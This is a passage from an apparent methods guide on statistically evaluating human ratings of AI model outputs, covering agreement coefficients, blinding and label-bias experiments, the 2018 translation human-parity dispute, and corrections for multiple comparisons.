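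Five systems probably need more raters than seven because of the correlation threshold. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so a ranking with one such swap meets the target only when there are seven systems. The systems ranked second and third were statistically indistinguishable in the full data, so swaps between them must have been common.

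These rater counts also depend on how far apart the systems are. The best speech system won 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%, so a handful of listeners could rank those two correctly. *Whose Gold?* (2026) similarly argues that a stable ranking on a six-model leaderboard mostly reflects large gaps between the models. Groups of raters can still disagree considerably about individual items when the ranking is stable.

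### Applying the method to ratings of model outputs

For ratings of model outputs, Homan and colleagues suggest dropping the answer key and modelling the distribution of ratings that each system receives. To study a gap in candour, researchers would also need to change the disturbance so that it lowers system B's ratings by a chosen average amount, with the reduction varying between prompts and raters. Even with resampling, they would still have to decide the size of the average reduction and how much it varies, which are the hardest decisions in a power simulation.

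The artificial-system results also have not yet been tested on new data. Checking a recommended split would require repeatedly collecting more ratings than the design calls for, which Pandita and colleagues could not afford. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists such a test as future work.

The loss of rater identities is an easier obstacle to remove. *Whose Gold?* could not use two of the four datasets it examined because the published files did not record which person gave which label. An anonymous rater number next to each rating would have been enough.

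## Agreement between raters: what the coefficients show and do not show

When a dataset records who gave each rating, researchers can measure how far the raters agree. Agreement shows whether different people give the same labels to the same outputs, and papers often present it as evidence that the ratings are sound. It does not show whether a study can detect a difference between two models. A study can have high agreement and low power to detect such a difference, or the reverse.

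### The main coefficients

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally common labels, and on a third if there are three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

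The expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It can be much lower than percent agreement. In Mei and colleagues' check of their coders, for example, 81% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.51.

Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three people label a reply "safe", "safe" and "unsafe", one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement for that reply is one third.

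Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The researchers choose a distance between labels. With squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5, whereas ordinary kappa treats the two alike. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset.

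The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Some versions count differences in raters' general harshness as error, and others exclude them.

| Coefficient | Kind of rating | Who rates what |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | The same two raters judge every item |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered labels | Every item has the same number of ratings, but the raters may change |
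| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance | Any number of raters, with gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more raters, with a version for each design |

Researchers often choose an agreement coefficient that does not suit their data. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) found 24 papers on text generation that reported agreement, and nine of them made this mistake.

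Cohen's kappa can also rise when two raters differ more in how often they use each label, even if they agree on the same number of items. In an example from *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004), two raters agree on 65 of 100 items. If they choose the first label 55 and 60 times, kappa is 0.29. If they choose it 75 and 40 times, kappa is 0.36. (The paper prints 0.418, but its own observed and expected agreement give 0.36.) Fleiss's kappa and alpha barely change, because they calculate chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

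Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that the choice should depend on the question. Cohen's version describes chance agreement between the two particular people who rated the outputs, and the pooled version describes it between any two raters. This is the same choice as between fixed and random raters, and a claim about how people in general would label the outputs requires the pooled version. In practice the two versions usually give similar results.

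### Why 90% agreement can mean a kappa of −0.05 or 0.80

Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 90 of them. The table, adapted from an example by Di Eugenio and Glass, shows two ways this could happen.

| | Nearly all safe | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first rater says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
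| Expected agreement | 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Each rater labelled 95% of the responses "safe", so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. The raters agreed slightly less often than that, which makes kappa negative. A larger sample with the same proportions would give the same kappa.

Di Eugenio and Glass consider the raters' agreement substantial in both cases. They recommend also reporting twice the observed agreement minus one, which is 0.80 in both columns. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. Each rater flagged five responses as unsafe and they never flagged the same one, so there is no evidence that they can recognise an unsafe response. When one label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater confirms. Their argument is better for safety research, where the rare responses are usually the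 reason for the study. Even when kappa is low, though, nearly all of the "safe" labels may well be right.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, give a real example in which three language models were the raters. The models labelled whether a medical chatbot's answers suggested lab tests or a specialist, and few answers did. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of answers, with a kappa of 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375. The percentages are nearly identical, but only OLMo and Qwen flagged the same answers with any regularity.

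Some researchers respond to low kappas by switching to a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa, which for two labels is the same formula that Di Eugenio and Glass recommend. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on records of AI agents' work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and an adjusted kappa of 0.853. The adjusted figure is the 92.6% on a different scale, so it adds no information. It also rises if researchers add labels that nobody uses, so 90% agreement becomes 0.80 with two labels and 0.875 with five. Printing the four counts from the table above would take little more space and show whether the raters ever agreed on the rare label.

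### Verbal labels and small samples

Many papers describe their coefficient using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". Krippendorff's convention is to discard data with values below 0.67. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's convention. Krippendorff proposed this cut-off only tentatively, and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

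A more basic problem is that kappa depends on the items as well as the raters, so equally skilled raters can get very different values. Suppose two raters each label safe and unsafe responses correctly 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If half of the responses are unsafe, their kappa is 0.81 ("almost perfect"). If 5% are unsafe, it is 0.45 ("moderate"), and if 1% are, it is 0.14 ("slight").

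*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) also objects to the Landis-Koch scale and proposes minimum alphas of 0.67, 0.70 and 0.80, depending on what is at stake. These stricter cut-offs still ignore how common each label is. The Landis-Koch scale is even less suitable for adjusted kappas. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of bias in economic advice, uses it to call the adjusted agreement of its translation checkers "almost perfect". With two labels, any agreement above 90% counts as "almost perfect", and two people who approve nearly everything will agree that often even if they don't read carefully.

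Verbal labels also do not show how imprecise a coefficient is. If two raters use two labels equally often and agree on 16 of 20 items, kappa is 0.60, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.95. That interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calculated its weighted kappas from a sample that also had 20 items, containing 28 legal issues, and described values between 0.40 and 0.74 as moderate to strong agreement.

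Kappa estimates are still noticeably uncertain with a few hundred items. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had two people rate the relevance of 280 papers and found a kappa of 0.31, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.39. With 20 papers, the interval would have run from about 0 to 0.6. These intervals reflect only the choice of papers, and another pair of raters might have agreed more or less.

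In very small samples, one case can greatly change kappa. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a criterion on which two raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases and kappa was 0.00, because one of them gave every case the same score. If both had given the rarer score to one of those 13 cases, kappa would have been 0.63. For another criterion, they agreed in all 14 cases, and the study again reports a kappa of 0.00. With perfect agreement, the formula gives 1, or zero divided by zero if every score is the same, so it cannot give 0.00.

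### One rater or the average of several

Most studies use the average of several ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater, measured for instance by an intraclass correlation, then:

reliability of the average of K raters = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.30 rises to 0.56 when the scores of three raters are averaged, and to 0.81 with ten. Raters who agree poorly as individuals can therefore produce a usable average. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If all ten raters prefer long answers, that shared preference raises the reliability estimate.

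*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, describes separate versions of the intraclass correlation for single ratings and for averages. If a paper reports 0.81 without specifying the version, the raters might be very consistent, or 0.81 might be the reliability of an average across ten raters whose individual reliability is 0.30. The difference matters when several people rate a small subset to measure agreement and one person rates the rest, because the single-rating figure applies to the rest.

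### Generalizability theory

Raters are only one source of error, and generalizability theory estimates several at once, using the same kind of variance terms as the formula for crossed designs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to essays by 30 American college students learning Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven now-superseded language models scored every essay from 0 to 6.

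The main result is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in students' average scores that reflects lasting differences between students. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI raters. Much of this gap came from unexplained variation in individual scores, which was more than four times as large for the AI raters.

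The theory also shows how a measurement can be poor even when raters agree closely. The table gives the variances that affect how the human raters ranked the students on the email task.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some students write better emails than others | 0.504 |
| A student does better on one email task than on another | 0.297 |
| A rater favours a particular student's writing | 0.054 |
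| Everything else | 0.088 |

Two raters who score the same email both see how well the student did on that task, so the first two rows count as agreement. The raters' reliability is (0.504 + 0.297) / 0.943, or 0.85. If the question is how good the student is at writing emails, only the first row counts, and the reliability of one rating of one email is 0.53. Even with unlimited raters, it would rise only to 0.63, because the student would still have written only one email.

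The same applies when language models take the place of students and prompts take the place of tasks. Raters can agree about every reply even when the researchers know little about how the model would respond to other prompts.

Song and colleagues' estimates are rough because two human raters show little about how much human raters vary in general. Four of the seven AI raters were versions of ChatGPT, so the seven are hardly a random sample of AI systems.

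### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers have traditionally treated low agreement as a defect. Artstein and Poesio write that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. Vague instructions, too little training and careless work can all cause low agreement. Most evaluations of generated text would fail by the usual standards. In the papers Amidei and colleagues examined, the average was 0.53 for Fleiss's kappa and 0.62 for alpha, both below Krippendorff's cut-off.

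Amidei and colleagues think human evaluations can still be useful when raters disagree. They revised the instructions several times in their pilot study, but some disagreement always remained. They attribute it to lasting differences in people's background knowledge, education and ideas about language. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, add that pressure to eliminate disagreement could lead researchers to reward less natural text.

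This argument is strongest for judgments such as offensiveness. James cites research that found large differences between countries in what people label as hate speech. If 60 of 100 people find a joke offensive, a majority vote records "offensive" and discards the other 40 opinions. James recommends considering "soft labels", which keep the share of raters who chose each answer. Keeping the individual labels is better still, because researchers can then check whether the disagreement is related to age, nationality or another characteristic.

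Disagreement can also come from how people use the scale. Amidei and colleagues analysed a dataset in which three experts rated 5,822 image captions from 1 to 4. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, but a rank correlation called Gamma was 0.98. Gamma somewhat exaggerates the consistency because it ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale. The experts ranked the captions in nearly the same order, but when their scores differed, the second expert usually scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. Such differences in generosity cancel out in a comparison of two systems when every rater scores both.

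A single coefficient cannot show why raters disagree. In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not only to accept or reject a set of categories. It can help to have people rate some items again after a few weeks. A rater who repeats their earlier ratings but differs from other raters probably has a stable opinion, while one who contradicts their earlier ratings was more likely careless or unsure what the question meant.

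How much disagreement is acceptable depends on what the study claims. When raters apply a precise rule, disagreement almost always means that one of them made a mistake. When they judge candour or flattery, it probably reflects both error and differences of opinion. Training raters until they agree removes both, and the study then measures how well replies follow the training rules, which may differ from how users see the replies.

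### Why agreement does not settle a comparison

High agreement doesn't show that raters measured the right thing. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can agree because they share a prejudice. If the instructions in the candour study told raters to count critical sentences, the raters would agree almost perfectly, and a model that criticised trivial flaws and ignored serious ones would score well.

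High agreement also does not guarantee that another team would give the same ratings. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's conditions for inferring that it would, which include fixed written instructions, explicit criteria for choosing raters and independent work. Colleagues who have worked together for years may agree because they know what the project is about, and raters who discuss difficult cases before scoring them are no longer independent.

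A study can miss a real difference even when its raters agree perfectly. In the invented study, perfect agreement would remove the rater terms from the variance formula, but B would still do better on some prompts than on others. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 0.021, and the study would probably miss a gap smaller than about 0.06.

Agreement coefficients also barely reflect raters' preferences between the models, even though those preferences can matter most in a small study. Suppose candour varies across replies with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.20. Ignoring differences in raters' harshness, the single-rater reliability is 0.61. Adding the preferences assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.05, lowers it only to 0.60. Yet with three raters and 100 prompts, those preferences account for 70% of the variance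 of the gap between the models.

Such preferences can reverse a result. Liu and colleagues compared a chatbot's answers to prompts written with and without attention to detail. OLMo's ratings showed the answers to the less detailed prompts recommending a doctor's visit significantly more often, while Qwen's ratings of the same answers showed them doing so significantly less often.

Low agreement does not rule out a clear difference in averages. Suppose three raters each call 40% of model A's replies candid and 60% of model B's, but each picks those replies at random, independently of the others. Their kappa is about 0.04, so the labels are almost useless for judging any single reply. But if each model answers 100 prompts, its average is based on 300 labels. The gap of 0.20 between the models then has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is clear.

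## Experiments on the rating procedure: blinding, rater expertise and context

Two models' ratings can differ by far more than chance would explain, for reasons that have little to do with the models. The raters may have known which model was new, or the task may have made important faults hard to see. Researchers have tested such explanations by keeping the texts the same and changing what raters know, who the raters are, or how much of the text they see.

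### What blinding has to hide

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing which system produced an output. In the candour study, the researchers would at least remove the model names. They should also hide the hypothesis, because raters who know the company hopes for a more candid model may look harder for candour. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), readers rated paragraphs on 29 qualities, from writing quality to the writer's politics. Its researchers did not tell them who had written the paragraphs and never mentioned AI. The long list of qualities probably also made the study's purpose harder to guess.

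Position alone can create a measured difference. Suppose raters pick the left-hand text 55% of the time when two texts are equally good. If B always appears on the left, it gets a preference margin of 0.05 even though it is no better. Randomising the position for every pair removes this advantage on average. Randomising the order of prompts likewise removes, on average, the bias that arises when raters get tired or stricter as they go.

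Analysts can also be blind if they work with codes such as "system 1" and "system 2" until they have settled the exclusions and the test. Even a careful study such as *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) excluded one translator who did badly on control items and some ratings by people who had already seen the same sentences in context. Both exclusions were reasonable, and an analyst could make them without knowing which system would benefit.

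Listing who knew what is clearer than calling a study "double-blind", because readers can't tell from that term which of these steps the researchers took. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, use it because the co-author behind the rating software had not worked on the translation systems, and the developers had not seen the human translations used for comparison. Neither fact shows whether the analysts knew which scores belonged to which system.

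### Experiments that change only the label

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to compare pairs of passages that told the same story in the same style. One passage in each pair came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. Each person saw five of the 30 pairs and chose the passage that fitted the style better. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

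| What readers saw | Share choosing the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|
| No labels and no mention of AI | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

Blind readers had a modest but significant preference for GPT-4's passages, which a study with correct labels would have missed. Swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points. The published confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be if every choice came from a different person, but the shift is too large for that to matter much. A more serious objection is that the labels named Queneau, so some readers may have favoured a famous author over an unknown one. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, using only language models as raters, and found a similar effect.

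Other experiments found similar effects. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human from AI text without labels, yet they favoured text labelled "Human Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people. Ratings fell when people believed that an AI had written a text or helped with it, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. If the average rating were 5 on a seven-point scale, that drop would be about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the gap in the invented study.

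The effect depends on the task. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports that labelling messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them. People may also doubt the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, some participants rejected or reinterpreted the stated source because the style didn't seem to fit. An experiment that includes such people in its average may understate how much people's actual beliefs about the source affect their judgements.

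None of these experiments compares two versions of the same assistant. Raters in the candour study might have no prior opinion of A or B, or they might expect the newer model, B, to be better, and then a visible label would raise B's ratings. The experiments show that beliefs about the source can shift ratings by as much as the differences that small studies look for, but they do not provide a correction that researchers could apply to another study.

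### When the text gives the system away

Removing the models' names may not be enough to blind raters, because one model may write longer replies or use more bullet points. After twenty prompts, a rater may recognise the two styles and start to prefer one. Putting all outputs into a common format helps only partly. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave AI-written research papers the same conference template as human ones, and the two sets still differed in concision, vocabulary and complexity. Reformatting can also remove something that matters. If users will see the bullet points, raters who don't are judging a slightly different product.

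Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the source. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a small study in which five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays for quality and for the likelihood that AI had written them. Half the essays were by AI, and most of the officers could partly tell which, so their quality ratings were not fully blind even though nobody had told them the source.

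When raters guess how a text was produced, accuracy near chance is hard to interpret. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), raters judged image descriptions written by people working alone or with AI, and guessed how each one had been produced.

| Actual source | Guessed "human" | Guessed "human and AI" | Guessed "AI alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
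| Human alone | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| Human and AI | 30 | 20 | 16 |

Only 40 of the 132 guesses were right, slightly fewer than random choice among three options would give. The study suggests that the ratings may therefore have been unbiased. But wrong guesses can bias a comparison as much as right ones if they are more common for one system. Raters attributed 42% of the purely human texts to AI alone, compared with 24% of the mixed ones. If the guesses were independent, the overall pattern has a p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a prejudice against AI would have lowered the ratings of the human texts.

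The possible bias is roughly the difference between the two systems in how often raters attribute their outputs to the favoured source, multiplied by the effect of that belief on the rating. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give example figures in *Beauty Is Human*, a reanalysis of an experiment on ten poems, half by well-known poets and half by ChatGPT 3.5. People told that a poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than people told that an AI had. Another 230 people were told nothing about authorship and, after rating each poem, guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They rated the poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than the others.

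These 230 people also rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human ones. They guessed that a human had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems. Even if belief caused the whole 0.89-point difference, this gap in guesses would explain only about 0.05 points of the AI poems' lead. A gap of 40 percentage points would have explained about 0.36 points.

It is unclear how much of the 0.89 points is an effect of belief, because liking a poem may also lead people to conclude that it is human. Correct guesses therefore do not prove that the blinding failed. If B is more candid and raters expect the new model to be more candid, they will often identify it by its candour, the quality they are judging. Adjusting the ratings for the guesses could then remove part of the real difference.

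Asking raters what gave the system away can help separate these cases, although their answers are not fully reliable. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which over 11,000 people judged whether 50 pictures were made by humans or AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for differences between pictures and between people. The difference was about the same for people who said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as malformed hands.

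The guessing question should come after all the ratings, since it draws attention to the source. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, similarly found that when raters had to check replies for a list of errors, their overall scores were more closely related to those errors than those of raters who had not seen the list. As with the ratings, each person's guesses are worth reporting separately, because the average can hide one rater who was not blind at all.

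### The dispute over human parity in translation

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in 2018 that their system had reached parity with professional translators in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations, so a small enough study would nearly always find it.

In their own study, bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5, a difference of 0.017 standard deviations, with at least 1,827 scores for each. If the scores had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.08, so any real preference would probably be small. The true interval is wider, because the scores came from three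 runs on the same sample of sentences with nearly the same annotators. Still, the study could detect that human corrections of Google Translate's output were worse, at 67.3.

Läubli and colleagues suspected that the procedure hid a real difference. They had professional translators choose between the human and machine translations from the same data. Some raters saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Others saw only the translations and judged which was better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles.

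| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% | 0.24 |
| Meaning | Whole article | 104 | 74 | 58% | below 0.05 |
| Quality of English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% | below 0.01 |
| Quality of English | Whole article | 99 | 44 | 69% | below 0.001 |

Professional raters and pairwise choices did not change the verdict on meaning when raters saw single sentences, but showing them whole articles did. The rise from 46% to 58% is itself statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01) if the choices were independent. For example, in one article about an app, the human translator consistently called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice this inconsistency.

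The results also depended on what raters were asked to judge. Those who judged only the English preferred the human translation even in single sentences. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was considered a strength of machine translation. They suggest that the other group, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more lenient towards literal translations.

Läubli and colleagues note that Toral and others, who were also reassessing the evidence in 2018, stressed the importance of expert translators. Toral and others also pointed out that test sets often use the same texts for both directions of translation, so some of the "Chinese" originals are themselves translations from English. Läubli and colleagues avoided this problem by using only articles first written in Chinese.

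The paper's own evidence on meaning is weaker than the p-value suggests. Four people judged the same 50 articles, so the 178 choices were not independent, and kappas between raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. If two judgments of the same article have a correlation of 0.2, the p-value rises from about 0.03 to about 0.07, without accounting for any lasting preferences of the four raters. The result for the English of whole articles remains significant after the same adjustment.

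Power was also modest. If the true preference is 58%, even 178 independent choices have only about a 60% chance of reaching significance, so about four in ten repetitions would again have met the 2018 definition of "parity". By Lee's rule, 90% power would require about 370 choices. But even a larger sample and a proper equivalence test would not support a claim of parity if the task kept raters from seeing the differences.

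### Experts and general readers

Expertise made a much larger difference in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared excerpts by expert writers with AI imitations. The raters were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing by nearly eight to one. The general readers chose the AI's writing in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Agreement on writing quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

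Recruiting another 5,000 general readers would give a more precise estimate of what general readers like, but would not bring that estimate closer to the trained readers' view. The right group of raters depends on the claim. Editors are better raters if the candour study tests whether feedback on a novel identifies its main weakness, but the raters should be users if it tests whether users find the feedback candid.

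Researchers should also check what a paper means by "expert". Läubli and colleagues point out that the "experts" whom earlier studies compared with crowd workers were computational linguists who built translation systems and might not have been expert translators. One of those studies concluded that, with proper quality control, crowd workers alone could evaluate translation systems.

It is uncertain how far these lessons extend to AI behaviour. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, observe that most research on evaluation methods covers summarisation and translation, and that people implicitly assume the findings apply elsewhere. The translation system in the 2018 dispute also worked on one sentence at a time, so whole articles were an especially hard test for it. Still, context plausibly matters when rating flattery too, since a rater who sees a single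 reply cannot tell whether the assistant has praised three earlier drafts in the same words.

### Confident replies and authors as raters

Raters can also miss faults because of how a reply sounds. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models write cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked whether each reply contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

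| Tone of the reply | Factual errors according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. In a related experiment by the same team, crowd workers agreed well about factual errors (chance-corrected coefficient 0.64), but they may have agreed partly because they overlooked the same mistakes. They also marked replies as less factual when the replies belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts separately from relevance. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the details.

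Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings, in the right-hand column, are "not strictly" unbiased. They had predicted that confidence would hide errors, and could probably recognise the tone of each reply. The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious replies and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference of 12 points with a 95% interval from about −2 to 27. It is therefore unclear whether assertive replies really contained more errors. The argument about crowd workers requires only that assertive replies did not contain far fewer errors, and the researchers' ratings support this unless those ratings were badly biased.

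The problem is usually worse when authors rate their own system. They know what the new version is supposed to do, and after months of reading its outputs they can often recognise it under any code name. Using outside raters avoids this. If the task requires the authors' expertise, an outsider can rate an overlapping sample, and the paper can report both sets of results. A disagreement might reflect the outsider's inexperience or the authors' hopes. When the ratings concern factual errors, a third person can look up the disputed facts. Ratings of candour can't be checked this way, so independent raters matter more for them.

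### More ratings of a biased comparison

The variance formula for crossed designs has no term for a bias that all raters share, and this bias does not shrink as the study grows. Suppose A and B are equally candid, but B's tidy formatting raises its ratings by 0.05 on average. With the variances of the invented study, the results would be as follows:

| Raters | Prompts | 95% interval: estimate plus or minus | Chance of wrongly finding B significantly better |
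|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.07 | 32% |
| 30 | 300 | 0.04 | 78% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.02 | over 99% |

When the rating procedure creates a false difference, the largest study is the most likely to reach the wrong conclusion, and its narrow interval makes that conclusion look secure. A larger sample also doesn't help when the procedure hides a real difference, as rating single sentences probably did in the translation studies. Collecting more scores of isolated sentences would have given a narrower interval around the same apparent tie.

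Part of the budget is therefore better spent on varying the procedure. The researchers could randomly assign half the raters to see replies in their original format and half to see them as plain text, then compare the gap between B and A in the two halves. This would show how much formatting contributes to the gap, but not whether users would be wrong to care about it. If each half has its own raters and prompts, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall gap, so a small study will detect only large effects of the procedure.

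## Many comparisons, repeated looks and choices made after seeing the data

Comparing two rating formats adds one more test to a study that may already contain many. Suppose the company has four versions of its assistant and raters score five qualities, such as candour and clarity. Four versions make six pairs, and comparing each pair on all five qualities takes 30 tests. If all 30 null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

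These 30 tests are not independent, because the pairs share systems and a reply that seems candid may also seem clear. For six pairs on one quality, the family-wise error rate is about 20%. For all five qualities, it is between 20% (if every reply got the same score on all five) and 68% (if the five sets of scores were unrelated). The expected number of false positives is 1.5 either way, so when the qualities are closely related, fewer studies have any false positives, but those that do tend to have more of them. A system that wins "on four of five criteria" may owe all four wins to the same lucky sample.

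### Three ways to correct a list of p-values

Suppose the researchers compare only A and B, but separately for six kinds of prompt. The table lists the six p-values from smallest to largest, with the threshold each must meet under three common corrections.

| Kind of work | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Essays | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
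| Business plans | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Emails | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Computer code | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Recipes | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 if uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0083 for each of the six tests here. The chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 5% however the tests are related. Only the result for poems remains significant after the correction.

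Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at business plans, so that comparison and all those with larger p-values count as non-significant. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

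The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The limit for the p-value in position i is i × 0.05/6. The researchers start with the largest p-value, at the bottom of the list, and move up until one meets its limit. They then count that result and all those above it as significant. Recipes and code miss their limits and emails meet theirs, so business plans also count as significant, although their p-value of 0.026 is above its own limit. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. It works well for choosing which results to follow up, but it gives weaker support for a claim about any particular one.

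With 30 tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0017, so an estimate must be 3.14 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Keeping power at 80% then requires about twice the sample. With the original sample, power drops to 37%.

With only three raters, correcting for many comparisons raises the threshold far more. If the researchers treat raters as a sample, the invented study has about three degrees of freedom, and the corrected threshold is about 11 standard errors, or more than half the rating scale. With ten raters and the same 100 prompts, the corrected threshold is about 0.11.

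Correcting for multiple comparisons also does not fix p-values that were already wrong. If the analysis of the three-rater study ignores differences between raters, each test still has a false-positive rate of about 8% after the Bonferroni correction, instead of the intended 0.17%.

### How many datasets, and which ones

Computational linguists often test a system on many datasets and count those with p below 0.05. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show that this count is unreliable. They recommend Holm's procedure for identifying the datasets on which two systems differ. They estimate the number of such datasets by testing whether at least one shows a difference, then at least two, and so on until a test fails.

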